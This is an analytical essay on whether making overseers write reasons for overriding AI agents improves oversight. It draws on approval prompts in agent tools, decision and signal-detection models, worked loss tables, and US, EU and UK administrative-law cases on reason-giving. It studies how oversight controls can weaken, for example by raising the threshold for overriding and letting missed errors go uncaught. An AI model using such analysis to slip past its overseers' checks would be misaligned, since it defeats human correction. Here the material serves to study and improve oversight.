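# Does requiring written reasons for overriding an AI agent improve human oversight?

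## What is a reason requirement, and how could it change an override?

A reason requirement is a rule that people must record why they made a decision. If they don't, the decision is either blocked or marked "unexplained". Courts and public authorities have worked under such rules for decades, and hospitals have built them into prescribing software. Some organisations now require people who supervise AI systems to write down why they reject or reverse what a system does. Having to give a reason may make supervisors look harder at the case, but they may also fill the record with stock phrases or accept whatever the system proposes because it is easier.

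For example, a software developer might set an AI system to remove unused files from her company's code. Partway through, the system asks permission to run a command that deletes a folder of old database exports, and a prompt shows her the command with the options Yes and No. She remembers that the finance team's monthly report still uses that folder, so she picks No. A box headed "Reason for refusal" opens, and she can't do anything else in the session until she types something into it. If she had picked Yes, the command would have run immediately and no box would have appeared.

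She supervises an AI agent, which is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as running commands or moving money, as well as giving advice. She is the overseer, the person who can approve, reject, stop or reverse what the agent does. Her No is an override, and so is changing an action before it runs, stopping one halfway, undoing one afterwards or setting aside a recommendation. An override log is an organisation's record of these decisions, including their context and any reasons people gave.

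In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgment, fixed criteria or the law calls for it, in order to reduce the risks of using the system. They judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. By that standard, a long log of overrides has value only if it helps reduce harm. The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a main safeguard, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists the abilities the Act calls for, including intervening, reversing, overriding and disregarding outputs. A reason requirement leaves people with all of these abilities but adds a step to using them.

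The compulsory box in the developer's case is invented, but some real tools have an optional version. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, asks its user for approval before running many commands, and the user can add a comment to a Yes or a No. According to Anthropic's documentation, a comment on a Yes reaches the model after the command has run. A comment on a No reaches the model as the reason for the denial, and the agent keeps working, whereas a No without a comment in the main conversation stops the turn. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation for a software framework for building agents, describes a similar option. A reviewer who rejects an action can add a message telling the model why, but a reviewer who approves one can't add a message.

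Neither arrangement guarantees that a reason is logged. Claude Code can export an event for every permission decision. Anthropic's list of what the event contains includes whether the action was accepted or rejected, the tool, the time, and whether the decision came from a person at a prompt or from a preset rule, but it has no field for a reason. An organisation that kept only these events could count its refusals but not tell why anyone refused.

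### How requirements differ

The developer's box opened only because she refused. This requirement is one-sided because it applies to overriding but not to accepting. A British Home Office tool for immigration cases has worked the same way. A two-sided requirement would have made her justify a Yes as well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends two-sided requirements as one of several remedies for reviewers approving things without real thought.

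She might have had to pick a code from a menu ("wrong target", "needs review", "other") or write a reason in her own words. Picking a code takes a second or two and produces categories that someone can count. Writing a reason takes longer, but it would let her mention the finance report, the one fact that matters in her case. She could also write boilerplate, standard wording that would fit almost any case and so tells a reader little about this one. For example, "Not appropriate at this time" would also have reopened her session.

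When the overseer writes the reason also varies. With an approval prompt, the overseer writes it before the action runs, while the agent waits. If the agent runs without prompts, the overseer reverses an action afterwards, perhaps days later, knowing how it turned out and no longer sure what the evidence looked like at the time. Reasons written before and after the action are rather different, even on the same form.

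Reason requirements also differ in who reads the reason. In Claude Code and LangChain, the agent itself reads it and can try another way of doing the job. Elsewhere, the reader may be a line manager, an auditor, the engineers who maintain the agent, or nobody. In their template for documenting oversight, Gaube and colleagues say that where people decide whether to intervene, the organisation should record the rationale, for accountability and audit.

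The effect of a written reason depends on how its reader uses it. A manager might use the log to check whether the overseer weighed the evidence sensibly. The overseer then works under process accountability, the expectation of having to justify how she reached a decision. Or the manager might open the log only after something has gone wrong, to find someone to blame. That is closer to outcome accountability, the expectation of having to answer for how a decision turned out. In many workplaces, presumably, the text goes into a database and has no consequence for anyone.

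### Four outcomes, and why the override rate hides them

An overseer can accept or override an agent's action, and the action can be right or wrong. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, base their analysis on the four combinations. Accepting a right action is a correct acceptance, and overriding a wrong one is a correct override. Accepting a wrong action is a missed error, and overriding a right one is a wrongful override.

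| | The overseer accepts | The overseer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| The action was right | Correct acceptance | Wrongful override |
| The action was wrong | Missed error | Correct override |

The override rate uses the total of the right-hand column, without separating the rows. Schoeffer and colleagues show how much this conceals with a small example. An AI system makes ten recommendations, of which seven are right, and a person overrides three, so the override rate is 30% whichever three they choose. If all three overrides fall on errors, all ten final decisions are right. If two do, eight decisions are right; if one does, six; if none does, four. Overriding three at random would make 58% of decisions right on average, which is worse than the 70% the system achieves with nobody checking it.

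Final accuracy alone also hides whether people have become better at choosing what to override. The same paper describes two hypothetical changes to a decision tool, starting from people who accept half of its recommendations and get half their decisions right. One change makes them accept only 30% of the recommendations, and the other makes them accept 90%. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases. In the first, people choose what to override as well as they can at that override rate. In the second, every remaining override rejects a correct recommendation, and accuracy has risen only because people override less.

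Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measure whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Eight of them still reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer. Neither figure shows whether the advice was right. Override rates for real agents have the same limitation. Overseers approve the great majority of requests, and a low override rate could mean that the agent is very good or that the overseer has stopped reading the requests.

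In the two-option choices that Schoeffer and colleagues analyse, overriding a wrong answer automatically produces the right one. With an agent, a correct override often leaves more work to do. When the developer refuses to delete the folder, she prevents a harm, but the clearing-out still has to be done another way.

### Routes from a rule to a decision

Most obviously, a reason requirement makes an override more burdensome. The writing burden is the time, effort and exposure that the requirement adds. It includes exposure because somebody can later quote a written reason back to the person who wrote it. Gaube and colleagues name effort, delay and damage to reputation among the things that decide whether an intervention is practical, and they observe that the drawbacks people see in intervening also affect how they read the warning signs.

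McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, give a formal model of this, written with judges and doctors in mind. It carries over to agents with little change. Let *p* be the overseer's estimate of the probability that an action is wrong, *M* the cost of a missed error and *W* the cost of a wrongful override. Letting the action run has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*, plus the writing cost *d*. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

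*p* > (*W* + *d*) / (*W* + *M*).

If *W* is 1 and *M* is 10, an overseer who doesn't have to write a reason should block any action that she thinks has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being wrong, or about 9%. If writing the reason is as much of a nuisance to her as blocking a good action, *d* is 1 and the threshold doubles to 18%. If *d* reaches 10, the threshold is 100%, and she lets the action run even when she is certain that it is wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess say that this last case may look unrealistic for their main examples. It seems more realistic for an overseer who has a queue of two hundred prompts and no personal stake in the result. Her choice depends on how much *d* and *M* matter to her, and *d* may matter much more.

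They find that, in general, people follow the recommendation more as deviating from it becomes more burdensome, and that the organisation's losses rise or at best stay the same. This is because knowledge that only the human has goes unused. The agent had no information about the finance report, and if the developer decides that filling in the box isn't worth the effort, what the developer knows about the report won't affect the outcome.

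McLaughlin and Spiess briefly discuss an exception. The results assume that the decision-maker and the organisation agreed from the start on how bad each kind of mistake is. An overseer who is far too cautious and keeps blocking good work may do better once overriding is harder.

In this model, a one-sided requirement changes the threshold because only overriding takes extra writing. If accepting an action also requires written reasons, and writing them takes effort *e*, the threshold becomes (*W* + *d* − *e*) / (*W* + *M*). When *d* and *e* are equal, they cancel out and the threshold is the same as with no requirement. A two-sided requirement therefore need not bias the overseer towards either answer. But it requires much more writing, since overseers accept far more actions than they override, and tired people who must give a reason for every decision have a strong motive to use boilerplate.

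The main argument for reason requirements is that they add scrutiny, because an overseer who has to give a reason will examine the case more closely. To write "the finance report reads from this folder", the developer has to be reasonably sure that it does. She may check the report's settings and find that the finance team moved to another source last year, so she withdraws her No and avoids a wrongful override. Or she may confirm her suspicion and notice a second folder with the same problem. Scrutiny takes effort, and Raees and Papangelis note that people weigh mental effort against what they expect to gain from it. A rule that makes the effort compulsory can change that decision, provided that the overseer cannot satisfy it with a stock phrase.

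A one-sided requirement, however, applies this scrutiny only to actions the overseer already wants to refuse. Having to justify a refusal can weed out bad refusals, but the missed errors are among the actions she approves, which require no written reason. The rule would reduce missed errors only if she examined every action more carefully in case she ended up refusing it, or if the care she takes when writing reasons carried over to cases where she writes none. Either could happen, but automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking the evidence oneself, makes both less likely.

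Written reasons can also help after the decision, by giving others a record to learn from. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between people who correct single outputs as they come, people who watch the system over weeks and retrain or redesign it, and people who enforce rules and contracts. In their hospital example, a radiologist overrides a wrong reading and also reports the pattern, so that someone else can restrict the tool or take the matter to the vendor. A log of overrides without reasons would show these people where the problems are, and adding reasons might show them what the problems are. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the AI Act's demands into a checklist for hiring software, which includes whether human judgments that diverge from the system's output feed back into its updates. The benefit depends on somebody reading the log, and it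 comes later than the work of writing the reasons, usually to someone other than the person who wrote them.

### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers to show how these effects combine. An agent proposes 2,000 actions, of which 100 are wrong and 1,900 are right.

With no reason requirement, the overseer overrides 60 of the wrong actions and 190 of the right ones. If a requirement only adds the effort of writing, she needs to be more suspicious before she will override, and she overrides 30 wrong actions and 38 right ones. If it also makes her look harder, and this outweighs the deterrent effect of the extra writing, she overrides 70 wrong actions and 76 right ones. The last line of the table shows the result with no overseer, when every action runs.

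| | Missed errors | Wrongful overrides | Override rate | Loss if both mistakes cost 1 | Loss if a missed error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 40 | 190 | 12.5% | 230 | 590 |
| Writing cost only | 70 | 38 | 3.4% | 108 | 738 |
| Better scrutiny | 30 | 76 | 7.3% | 106 | 376 |
| No overseer | 100 | 0 | 0% | 100 | 1,000 |

If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the requirement appears to succeed whether it makes the overseer more careful or only more reluctant to override. Losses fall from 230 to 108 or 106, and nobody could tell from those totals which change had occurred. If missing an agent's error is ten times as bad as overriding the agent needlessly, better scrutiny lowers the loss from 590 to 376, while the effort of writing alone raises it to 738.

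A requirement that only adds the effort of writing helps only when a missed error is less than about five times as bad as a wrongful override. The effort raises the threshold for overriding, which prevents 152 wrongful overrides but lets 30 more errors through. If a missed error is *k* times as bad as a wrongful override, the loss is 40*k* + 190 with no requirement and 70*k* + 38 with the added effort. The requirement therefore reduces the loss when 30*k* < 152, or when *k* is less than about 5.1. Better scrutiny improves on no requirement at any value of *k*, because it reduces both kinds of mistake.

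Whether the ratio is above or below five in a real case depends on the action. If an overseer wrongly stops an agent from running a set of tests, the team loses a few minutes. Wrongly letting it delete the only copy of a database does so much more harm that the ratio is far above five. The law may also treat wrongly allowing an action as the worse error. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) suggests that the Act, by singling out automation bias, could amount to a choice to tolerate human error as long as it does not shift decisions to the machine. It also suggests that people who correct too much may fit the purpose of oversight better than people who correct too little. An organisation that agrees is setting *k* high, and should be wary of anything that makes overriding harder.

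The bottom row of the table shows that if a missed error and a wrongful override are equally harmful, this overseer does harm in all three situations, since the agent left alone would make only 100 errors. Schoeffer and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When an AI system is right 95% of the time, any override rate above 10% must leave the final decisions less accurate than the system's own. Here, a rate above 10% means more than 200 overrides, and more than 100 of those must be wrongful because there are only 100 errors to find. The overseer with no requirement makes 250 overrides. She is worth having only if a missed error is more than about 3.2 times as harmful as a wrongful override, which is surely true for many of the actions that organisations choose to put under human approval.

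### The same eyesight, a different threshold

An overseer for whom the requirement only adds the effort of writing is as good at telling right actions from wrong ones as an overseer with no requirement, even though one catches 60 errors and the other 30. In a simple model, each action causes the overseer some degree of unease. Wrong actions tend to cause more of it than right ones, but the two groups overlap because some good commands look alarming and some bad ones look routine. She overrides every action that causes unease above a certain threshold. If she raises the threshold, she blocks fewer good actions and misses more bad ones, but her sense of unease is no more accurate than before. She can block fewer good actions and also miss fewer bad ones only if the two groups overlap less, which means that she is seeing something she did not see earlier.

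This picture comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to people who supervise AI. The theory measures the overseer's ability separately from the position of her line. Let *H* be the share of wrong actions that she overrides and *F* the share of right actions that she overrides. Her ability, written *d′*, is Z(*H*) − Z(*F*), where Z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. The position of her line is −½[Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]. With no requirement, *H* is 60% and *F* is 10%, which puts *d′* at about 1.53 and the line at 0.51. If the requirement only adds the effort of writing, *H* is 30% and *F* is 2%, so *d′* is still about 1.53 but the line moves to 1.29. With better scrutiny, *d′* rises to about 2.28 and the line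 moves only to 0.61.

The same theory shows who might gain from a higher line. Suppose both groups of actions follow bell curves of equal width. The line the overseer draws with no requirement is then best if a missed error is about 8.6 times as bad as a wrongful override. The higher line, which she moves to because of the effort of writing reasons, is best if a missed error is about 2.6 times as bad. These numbers illustrate the exception in McLaughlin and Spiess's paper, where the effort of writing improves the decisions of an overseer who was too cautious for the stakes. An organisation that has not estimated the stakes cannot know whether it has such an overseer.

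*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) suggests that a tool's design can change how much evidence people need before they say yes, without changing their ability to judge correctly. In the experiment, 290 people in Britain saw sets of sixteen words and judged whether a particular theme was present. Some worked unaided. Others saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with a way to explore other readings. A last group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor *d′*, the measure of ability, differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation in any form accepted a theme on less evidence than people working unaided, and the shift was largest for those who also saw an explanation. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation stayed close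 to the unaided group. Knowing more about the task improved people's ability but did not affect how much evidence they needed.

The participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, and none of them had to write a reason for disagreeing. The shift was in how readily they accepted a theme. The result therefore doesn't directly measure how far requiring a written reason would move an overseer's threshold, but it does show that an evaluation of accuracy alone can miss such a shift completely.

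An override log is an even poorer guide than accuracy, because it leaves out the errors that nobody overrode. With no requirement, 60 of 250 overrides (24%) are correct. When the requirement only adds the effort of writing, 30 of 68 (44%) are correct. A manager who sees fewer overrides, a higher share of them correct, and a reason next to each one may well conclude that the rule has made people more discriminating. But the number of missed errors has risen from 40 to 70.

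The effort of writing reasons also shrinks the record that others are supposed to learn from. With no requirement, 60 of the agent's 100 errors appear in the log, though without an explanation. If that effort is the requirement's only effect, 30 do. Those 30 explained entries might still be more useful to the engineers than 60 unexplained ones. But suppose a missed error is ten times as bad as a wrongful override, and the overseer goes on catching 30% of wrong actions and blocking 2% of right ones. To bring the loss back to 590 and make up for the overseer's reluctance, the engineers would have to remove about a fifth of the agent's errors, cutting them from 100 to about 79 in every later batch of 2,000 actions.

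An organisation has to look at actions the overseer accepted to find out which of these situations it is in. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of agreements. The organisation can also use seeded errors, which are known wrong actions placed in the overseer's queue to measure how often she catches them. If she catches about 30 of 50 seeded errors before the requirement starts and about 15 of 50 afterwards, the requirement has raised the threshold, even if the reasons in the log are good.

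## Why does administrative law demand reasons, and does the demand improve decisions?

Administrative law is the body of rules on how ministers, regulators and other public authorities may use their powers. It has required officials to give written reasons for much longer than anyone has asked the same of people who oversee AI agents. Courts have had to decide what counts as a reason, when a reason comes too late and what to do about a false one. Lawyers have written much about what giving reasons should achieve, but few people have measured whether it does.

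### What the reasons are for

In the United States, the legal duty to explain decisions falls on agencies, which here means government bodies such as the Environmental Protection Agency. Kochan (2026) points out in *The Declaration of Independence as Kindling the American Culture of Reason-Giving* that the law doesn't oblige Congress, the courts, juries or, for the most part, the President to explain theirs. Agencies hold wide powers without being elected, and lawyers see giving reasons as a way to make up for that.

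Many lawyers expect the duty to give reasons to discipline officials. Martin Shapiro's *The Giving Reasons Requirement* (1992), which Kochan quotes, predicts that officials who have to give reasons will probably make more reasonable decisions and that the public can watch them more easily. Supporters of override reasons hope for the same added scrutiny. Legal realists have long doubted this prediction because they think judges decide first and look for reasons afterwards. Judges sometimes say that a judgment "will not write", and Schauer (2009), in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, takes this as a sign that most of them agree that the decision comes first. But a judge who can't write a justification for a decision may have to change it, which is the effect Shapiro predicted.

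Reasons also let somebody else check the decision. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about stopping welfare payments, the US Supreme Court held that officials must rely only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, and should state their reasons and the evidence they used to show that they have done so. Mashaw (2007), in *Reasoned Administration*, explains that stating reasons keeps the hearing from being a charade. The person who lost also needs the reasons to judge whether an appeal is worthwhile.

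Mashaw thinks the most basic benefit of giving reasons is not one of these practical ones. He argues that officials who use power over people without explaining it treat them as objects, not as people who can weigh a reason and answer back. He would therefore extend the right to reasons to decisions that no court will review. His argument doesn't apply to every override, since a developer who stops an AI agent from deleting a folder coerces nobody. But if the agent handles benefit claims, the claimant has the same interest in an explanation whether the overseer overrode the agent or accepted its proposal. In such cases, Mashaw's argument favours requiring reasons for both.

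A reason also commits the person who gives it, because it is almost always broader than the decision it supports. Schauer makes this argument in *Giving Reasons* (1995) and returns to it in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*. If someone tells a friend that he gives to Oxfam because it feeds starving children, the friend may fairly ask him to support another charity that does the same, and he will have to donate or explain how the two differ. Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise, because other people come to rely on it. The developer who writes "the finance report reads from this folder", rather than something noncommittal like "not appropriate at this time", has in effect announced that nobody should delete folders that live reports use, and a colleague can apply that to the next folder.

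Schauer also uses commitment to explain why the law so often excuses people from giving reasons. A court that gives a broad reason limits its freedom in cases it can't yet foresee, so a thin explanation may reflect prudence rather than laziness. Giving reasons also takes time, and trials would come to a standstill if judges had to explain every "sustained" and "overruled". To decide how much procedure the Constitution requires, American courts follow *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) and weigh what the person stands to lose, how far the extra step would reduce the risk of a mistake, and how much it would burden the government. Justice Thurgood Marshall had answered the objection about burden in an earlier dissent, writing that "it is not burdensome to give reasons when reasons exist." He was writing about a college that had declined to rehire a teacher, and his answer is harder to accept for an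 overseer who has two hundred prompts to review.

### What American courts accept as a reason

The text of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires little explanation from agencies. An agency that makes a general rule must publish its proposal, take comments and attach to the final rule a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. An agency that denies a written application in one of its proceedings must promptly give its grounds. Courts must set aside decisions that are "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Judges built much of the modern duty to give reasons on that provision, since they can't tell whether a decision was arbitrary unless they know the reasons behind it.

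The courts had already settled that only the agency's own reasons count. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they bought while the company was reorganising. The Commission relied on principles from earlier court decisions, which the Supreme Court read differently. Its own experience of reorganisations might have given the Commission good grounds, but it hadn't relied on them, and the Court refused to supply them. The Commission then reached the same result with a better explanation, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

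In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Secretary of Transportation had approved a motorway through a Memphis park without giving reasons at the time. When campaigners sued, the government produced sworn statements explaining the decision. The Supreme Court dismissed these as after-the-fact rationalisations and sent the case back to the trial court, which could call the Secretary to testify if necessary. Mashaw observes that this gives officials an incentive to write down their reasons when they decide, so that they don't have to explain old decisions in court. Under *United States v. Morgan* (1941), judges who have such a statement won't normally inquire further into the official's thinking.

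Written reasons therefore protect the American officials who give them, even though they also expose those officials in the same way that they expose an overseer. An overseer has much less incentive to write frankly if her reasons can only count against her.

In 1968 a federal appeals court had warned agencies against reading "concise general statement" too literally. It wanted to see which major issues of policy had come up and why the agency had reacted to them as it did. *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) is still the standard account of what an adequate explanation contains. The federal car-safety agency had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, because manufacturers planned to comply with belts that people could simply detach. The Supreme Court looked for a rational connection between the facts the agency had found and the choice it had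 made. An agency fails this test if it

- relies on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider,
- ignores an important aspect of the problem,
- gives an explanation that runs against the evidence, or
- reaches a view too implausible to put down to expertise.

The car-safety agency never discussed an obvious alternative, which was to keep the rule and require airbags. The Court said the agency had therefore given "no reasons at all" for rejecting it.

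By this standard, the developer couldn't just write that deleting the folder was risky. She would have to cite the fact that the finance report uses the folder, explain why that fact led her to refuse, and show that she had considered an obvious smaller step, such as letting the agent move the folder to an archive.

An agency's explanation can meet most of the legal requirements and still be untrue. In 2018 the Secretary of Commerce announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship, saying that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights law. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question since taking office, and that his staff had asked other government offices to request it before the Justice Department agreed to. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court accepted that the evidence could have supported the decision, but found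 that the stated reason appeared contrived and sent the matter back. The administration dropped the question. The challengers won with the help of files from outside the official record, which courts rarely let anyone see. A reviewer who reads only the written reason in an override log would have little chance of detecting that it was contrived.

In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court refused to consider new reasons that an agency gave for a decision it had already made. In 2017 the department ended a programme that protected from deportation people brought to the country as children. A judge gave the department a chance to explain itself better, and nine months after the original decision a new Secretary produced a fuller memorandum. The Court held that an agency in this position may elaborate on its original reasons, or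 make a fresh decision and give new reasons for it, but may not attach new reasons to the old decision. The memorandum largely did that, so the Court set the new arguments aside and found the original explanation inadequate. An override log would permit the same practice if it let an overseer rewrite her reason once she knew how things turned out.

Courts do enforce these rules. Kochan cites a count by Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott in which an inadequate rationale accounted for 20.7% of the cases that courts sent back to agencies in 1985. The count doesn't show whether the underlying decisions were bad, or whether the agencies made better ones afterwards.

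### The duty in Europe

The European Union has a much broader written duty. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state their reasons, whether they are general regulations or decisions about individuals. Mashaw notes that the article's predecessor applied even to general measures that people had no right to challenge in court. He takes this as a clue that reasons must do more than help judges.

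European courts require a statement of reasons that lets the people affected judge whether a challenge is worthwhile and lets the court carry out its review, but the statement needn't answer every argument. In *Heylens* (1987), French authorities had refused to recognise a Belgian football trainer's diploma without saying why. The Court of Justice held that they owed him reasons, either in the decision or afterwards if he asked for them. An override log could likewise require a full reason only on request, which would save a great deal of writing. But the overseer would then write her reason after the event and face the temptations that worried the American judges.

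English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons. The House of Lords confirmed this in *R v Home Secretary, ex parte Doody* (1993), but it also held that fairness could require reasons in particular cases, including Doody's, which concerned an override.

### Overruling the person who decided first

At the time of *Doody*, judges recommended how long a prisoner with a mandatory life sentence should serve as punishment, and the Home Secretary could set a different term. The Lords held that he had to tell the prisoner what the judges had recommended and give reasons if he departed from it. This duty to give reasons applied only to departures, and English planning law later developed a similar one. In *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), a council committee had approved a large housing scheme in a protected landscape without the cuts its planning officers advised. The UK Supreme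 Court held that the committee should have explained why, and the planning permission was quashed. When a committee follows its officers' advice, their report will normally supply the reasons.

This gives the asymmetry a justification that many override forms lack. A committee that accepts its officers' report adopts reasons already written down, which anyone can criticise. An overseer who approves an AI agent's proposal adopts whatever explanation the agent attached, which may be one line or nothing. Unless the agent must give reasons for its proposals, requiring reasons only for overrides leaves most decisions with no reasons from anybody.

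The closest American parallel is *Universal Camera Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1951). The company had dismissed an employee after he testified against its position at a labour hearing. An examiner heard the witnesses and concluded that the testimony wasn't the reason for the dismissal. The Board, working only from the written record, disagreed and ordered the company to take him back. The Supreme Court held that judges reviewing the Board's decision had to consider all the evidence, including the examiner's report. The Board could reject the examiner's findings without proving that he had clearly erred. But evidence that might otherwise have been enough to support its decision could look weaker when an impartial, experienced examiner who had watched the witnesses disagreed. When the appeals court reconsidered the case, it ruled against the Board. In *Greater Boston Television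 v. FCC* (1970), another appeals court added that an agency that departs from its examiner's findings should show that it has considered them attentively.

In *Universal Camera*, the examiner's report carried extra weight because he had seen the witnesses speak and the Board hadn't. That advantage matters most when the dispute is about who was telling the truth, and much less when anyone could draw the same inference from a document. By analogy, an overseer should want stronger grounds before she overrides an agent that has examined ten thousand log entries she hasn't read. She can act on much weaker grounds when she knows something the agent doesn't, such as which folder the finance team uses. The case doesn't justify treating every override as suspect. The Court also stressed that the examiner was impartial and experienced, so an organisation would have to establish how reliable an AI agent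 is before giving its proposals similar weight.

*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) concerned whether an agency needs a stronger justification to change a policy than to keep it. The Federal Communications Commission had generally tolerated a single passing swear word on air. It then adopted a stricter approach and found two of Fox's live award broadcasts indecent. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that a change of policy doesn't in itself need a stronger justification. The agency has to show that it knows it is changing the policy and give good reasons for the new one, but it doesn't have to prove that these are better than the reasons for the old one. It has to give a more detailed explanation if the new policy contradicts factual findings behind the old one, or if people have come to rely heavily on the old policy. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, thought that the agency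 should also have to explain why it had changed its mind.

The majority's approach would require fairly little of an overseer who overrides an agent. She would need to show that she knew what the agent had proposed and give a good reason for her own choice. She would need to explain more fully if she disputed a fact the agent had found, or if other work already depended on the action going ahead. If she had to fill in a form with the question "What was wrong with the agent's proposal?", she would have to justify more than the Supreme Court required of the Commission.

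### Do reasons slow officials down?

As courts demanded fuller explanations, agencies had more to write before they could act. McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, argued that procedures, analytical requirements and outside review had weighed down American rule-making. Lawyers call this slowdown ossification. He warned that agencies were starting to look for alternatives that gave the public less say. In the Center for Progressive Reform's *The Human Cost of Regulatory Ossification*, he later put part of the blame on judges, whose "hard look" at technical reasoning forced agencies to take great pains over it. Mashaw finds it ironic that judges ask for more explanation to avoid substituting their own policy for the agency's, when the demand may stop the agency from having a policy at all.

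The evidence for a general slowdown is weaker than the argument for one. Jason and Susan Yackee's *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) tested the idea on every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006. Agencies issued plenty of rules, fairly quickly. Procedural constraints even seemed to speed rules up, although this effect might fade or reverse as a proposal aged. Yackee and Yackee's *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) examined the number and speed of federal rules from 1950 to 1990, and again found little sign of a serious or widespread problem. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, describes earlier studies with similar findings. In one, William Jordan examined 71 cases in which courts had sent rules back, and concluded that this hadn't significantly impeded the agencies in pursuing their goals.

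Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that nothing in the Yackees' work contradicted the ossification thesis. He objected partly that counting months doesn't establish how many are too many. He suggested comparing agencies' speed with their statutory deadlines, which they rarely meet. That comparison shows that agencies are slow, but it doesn't isolate the effect of having to give reasons, because Congress may set unrealistic deadlines and agencies can miss them for lack of staff or money.

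Researchers on either side can count the rules that agencies issued, but they can't easily count the rules that officials never began because the explanation looked too daunting. An override log likewise has no entry for an override that the overseer decided wasn't worth explaining in writing.

### What researchers have measured

Part of the law's case for reasons doesn't depend on evidence that they improve decisions. Mashaw's argument from respect would hold even if they never did. Schauer's argument about commitment is mainly an account of what giving a reason means, and he admits that courts sometimes fail to follow their own reasons in later cases. But the claim that reasons discipline officials is a prediction about behaviour, and courts and scholars relied on it for decades with very little evidence. Katz and Zamir (2025) found that nobody had yet tested whether giving reasons affects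 people's willingness to depart from a legal rule when following it seems unjust, and they ran four experiments on the question in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*.

The most informative field study, *Empty Reasons?* (Stiglitz, 2025), examined a US government purchasing programme for small businesses whose owners are socially and economically disadvantaged. Since March 2011, officials who want to award a contract in this programme above a certain value, originally $20 million, without competition have had to justify it in writing, get another official's approval and publish the justification. Below that threshold, officials could still skip competition without explaining why. The legal test for skipping competition stayed the same above and below the threshold, so Stiglitz could compare how large and small contracts changed after the reform.

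In Stiglitz's 2021 draft of *Empty Reasons?*, the requirement reduced the probability of an award without competition by 35 to 50 percentage points. The higher estimates come from comparing contracts just above and just below the threshold. The published version casts doubt on that comparison because sophisticated parties had sorted their contracts around the threshold, so the lower estimates are safer to rely on.

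Officials had to explain only one of the options, and this moved them towards the other. Congress wanted more competition, so Stiglitz could treat the shift as compliance with the law. It doesn't show that each contract went to a better supplier or cost less. An overseer who had to explain only overrides would face the same pressure to accept the agent's proposals, whether or not they were right.

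The requirement also had side effects. Officials awarded fewer large contracts under the programme. Firms with tribal connections became less likely to win one, and firms around Washington became more likely to. Stiglitz suggests that Washington firms may have easier access to lawyers and other professionals who know how to produce a justification. Because the reform combined written justification with approval and publication, the study can't isolate the effect of the writing.

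Stiglitz's *Bureaucratic Reasoning* reports experiments on whether people in a position of trust abuse it less when they have to explain themselves. Requiring reasons strongly deterred abuse, but mainly when someone would review whether the reasons were reasonable. The experiments tested selfish behaviour, whereas an overseer who misses an agent's error is usually tired or mistaken. Stiglitz is also extrapolating when he moves from such experiments to agencies and courts, as a post in the Yale Journal on Regulation on his later book notes.

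### Who can send an override back?

Internal review may not improve decisions. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes about American veterans' benefits, must give written reasons for its decisions. For nearly 15 years, its staff attorneys also checked a random 5 to 10% of draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before it was issued. *Quality review of mass adjudication*, by Daniel Ho and co-authors, used this random selection and data on nearly 600,000 cases to measure the effect of the checks. Checking a draft had no appreciable effect on whether the veteran appealed or whether the appeal court found fault with the decision.

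The Board gave reasons whether or not anyone checked the draft, so the study measures the effect of a second reader, not the effect of writing reasons. The researchers blamed the review's design. The review was supposed to correct errors, but it also produced the Board's official accuracy rate, and those aims conflicted because every error a reviewer recorded made the Board look worse. In SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, they rejected the 94% accuracy rate that the Board reported for 2018, when it decided 62% more cases than in 2017. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found in 2023 that the Board still hadn't fully assessed the underlying causes of its common errors.

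A court reviewing an agency is in a stronger position because it is a separate institution with no stake in the agency's accuracy rate. Someone who lost brings the case, and so has a motive to find the flaws in the explanation. Officials write their explanations knowing that they may face such a challenge and that, if an explanation fails, the court can send the decision back and make them redo the work.

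Written reasons can have some value even when no court reviews them. In *Secret Reason-Giving*, Deeks (2019) argues that written reasons for classified national security decisions still provide a modest check and improve the decisions, though only people inside the government read them. That is encouraging for override logs, most of which will stay inside the organisation. But the veterans' board also had internal readers, who were lawyers employed full-time to look for errors.

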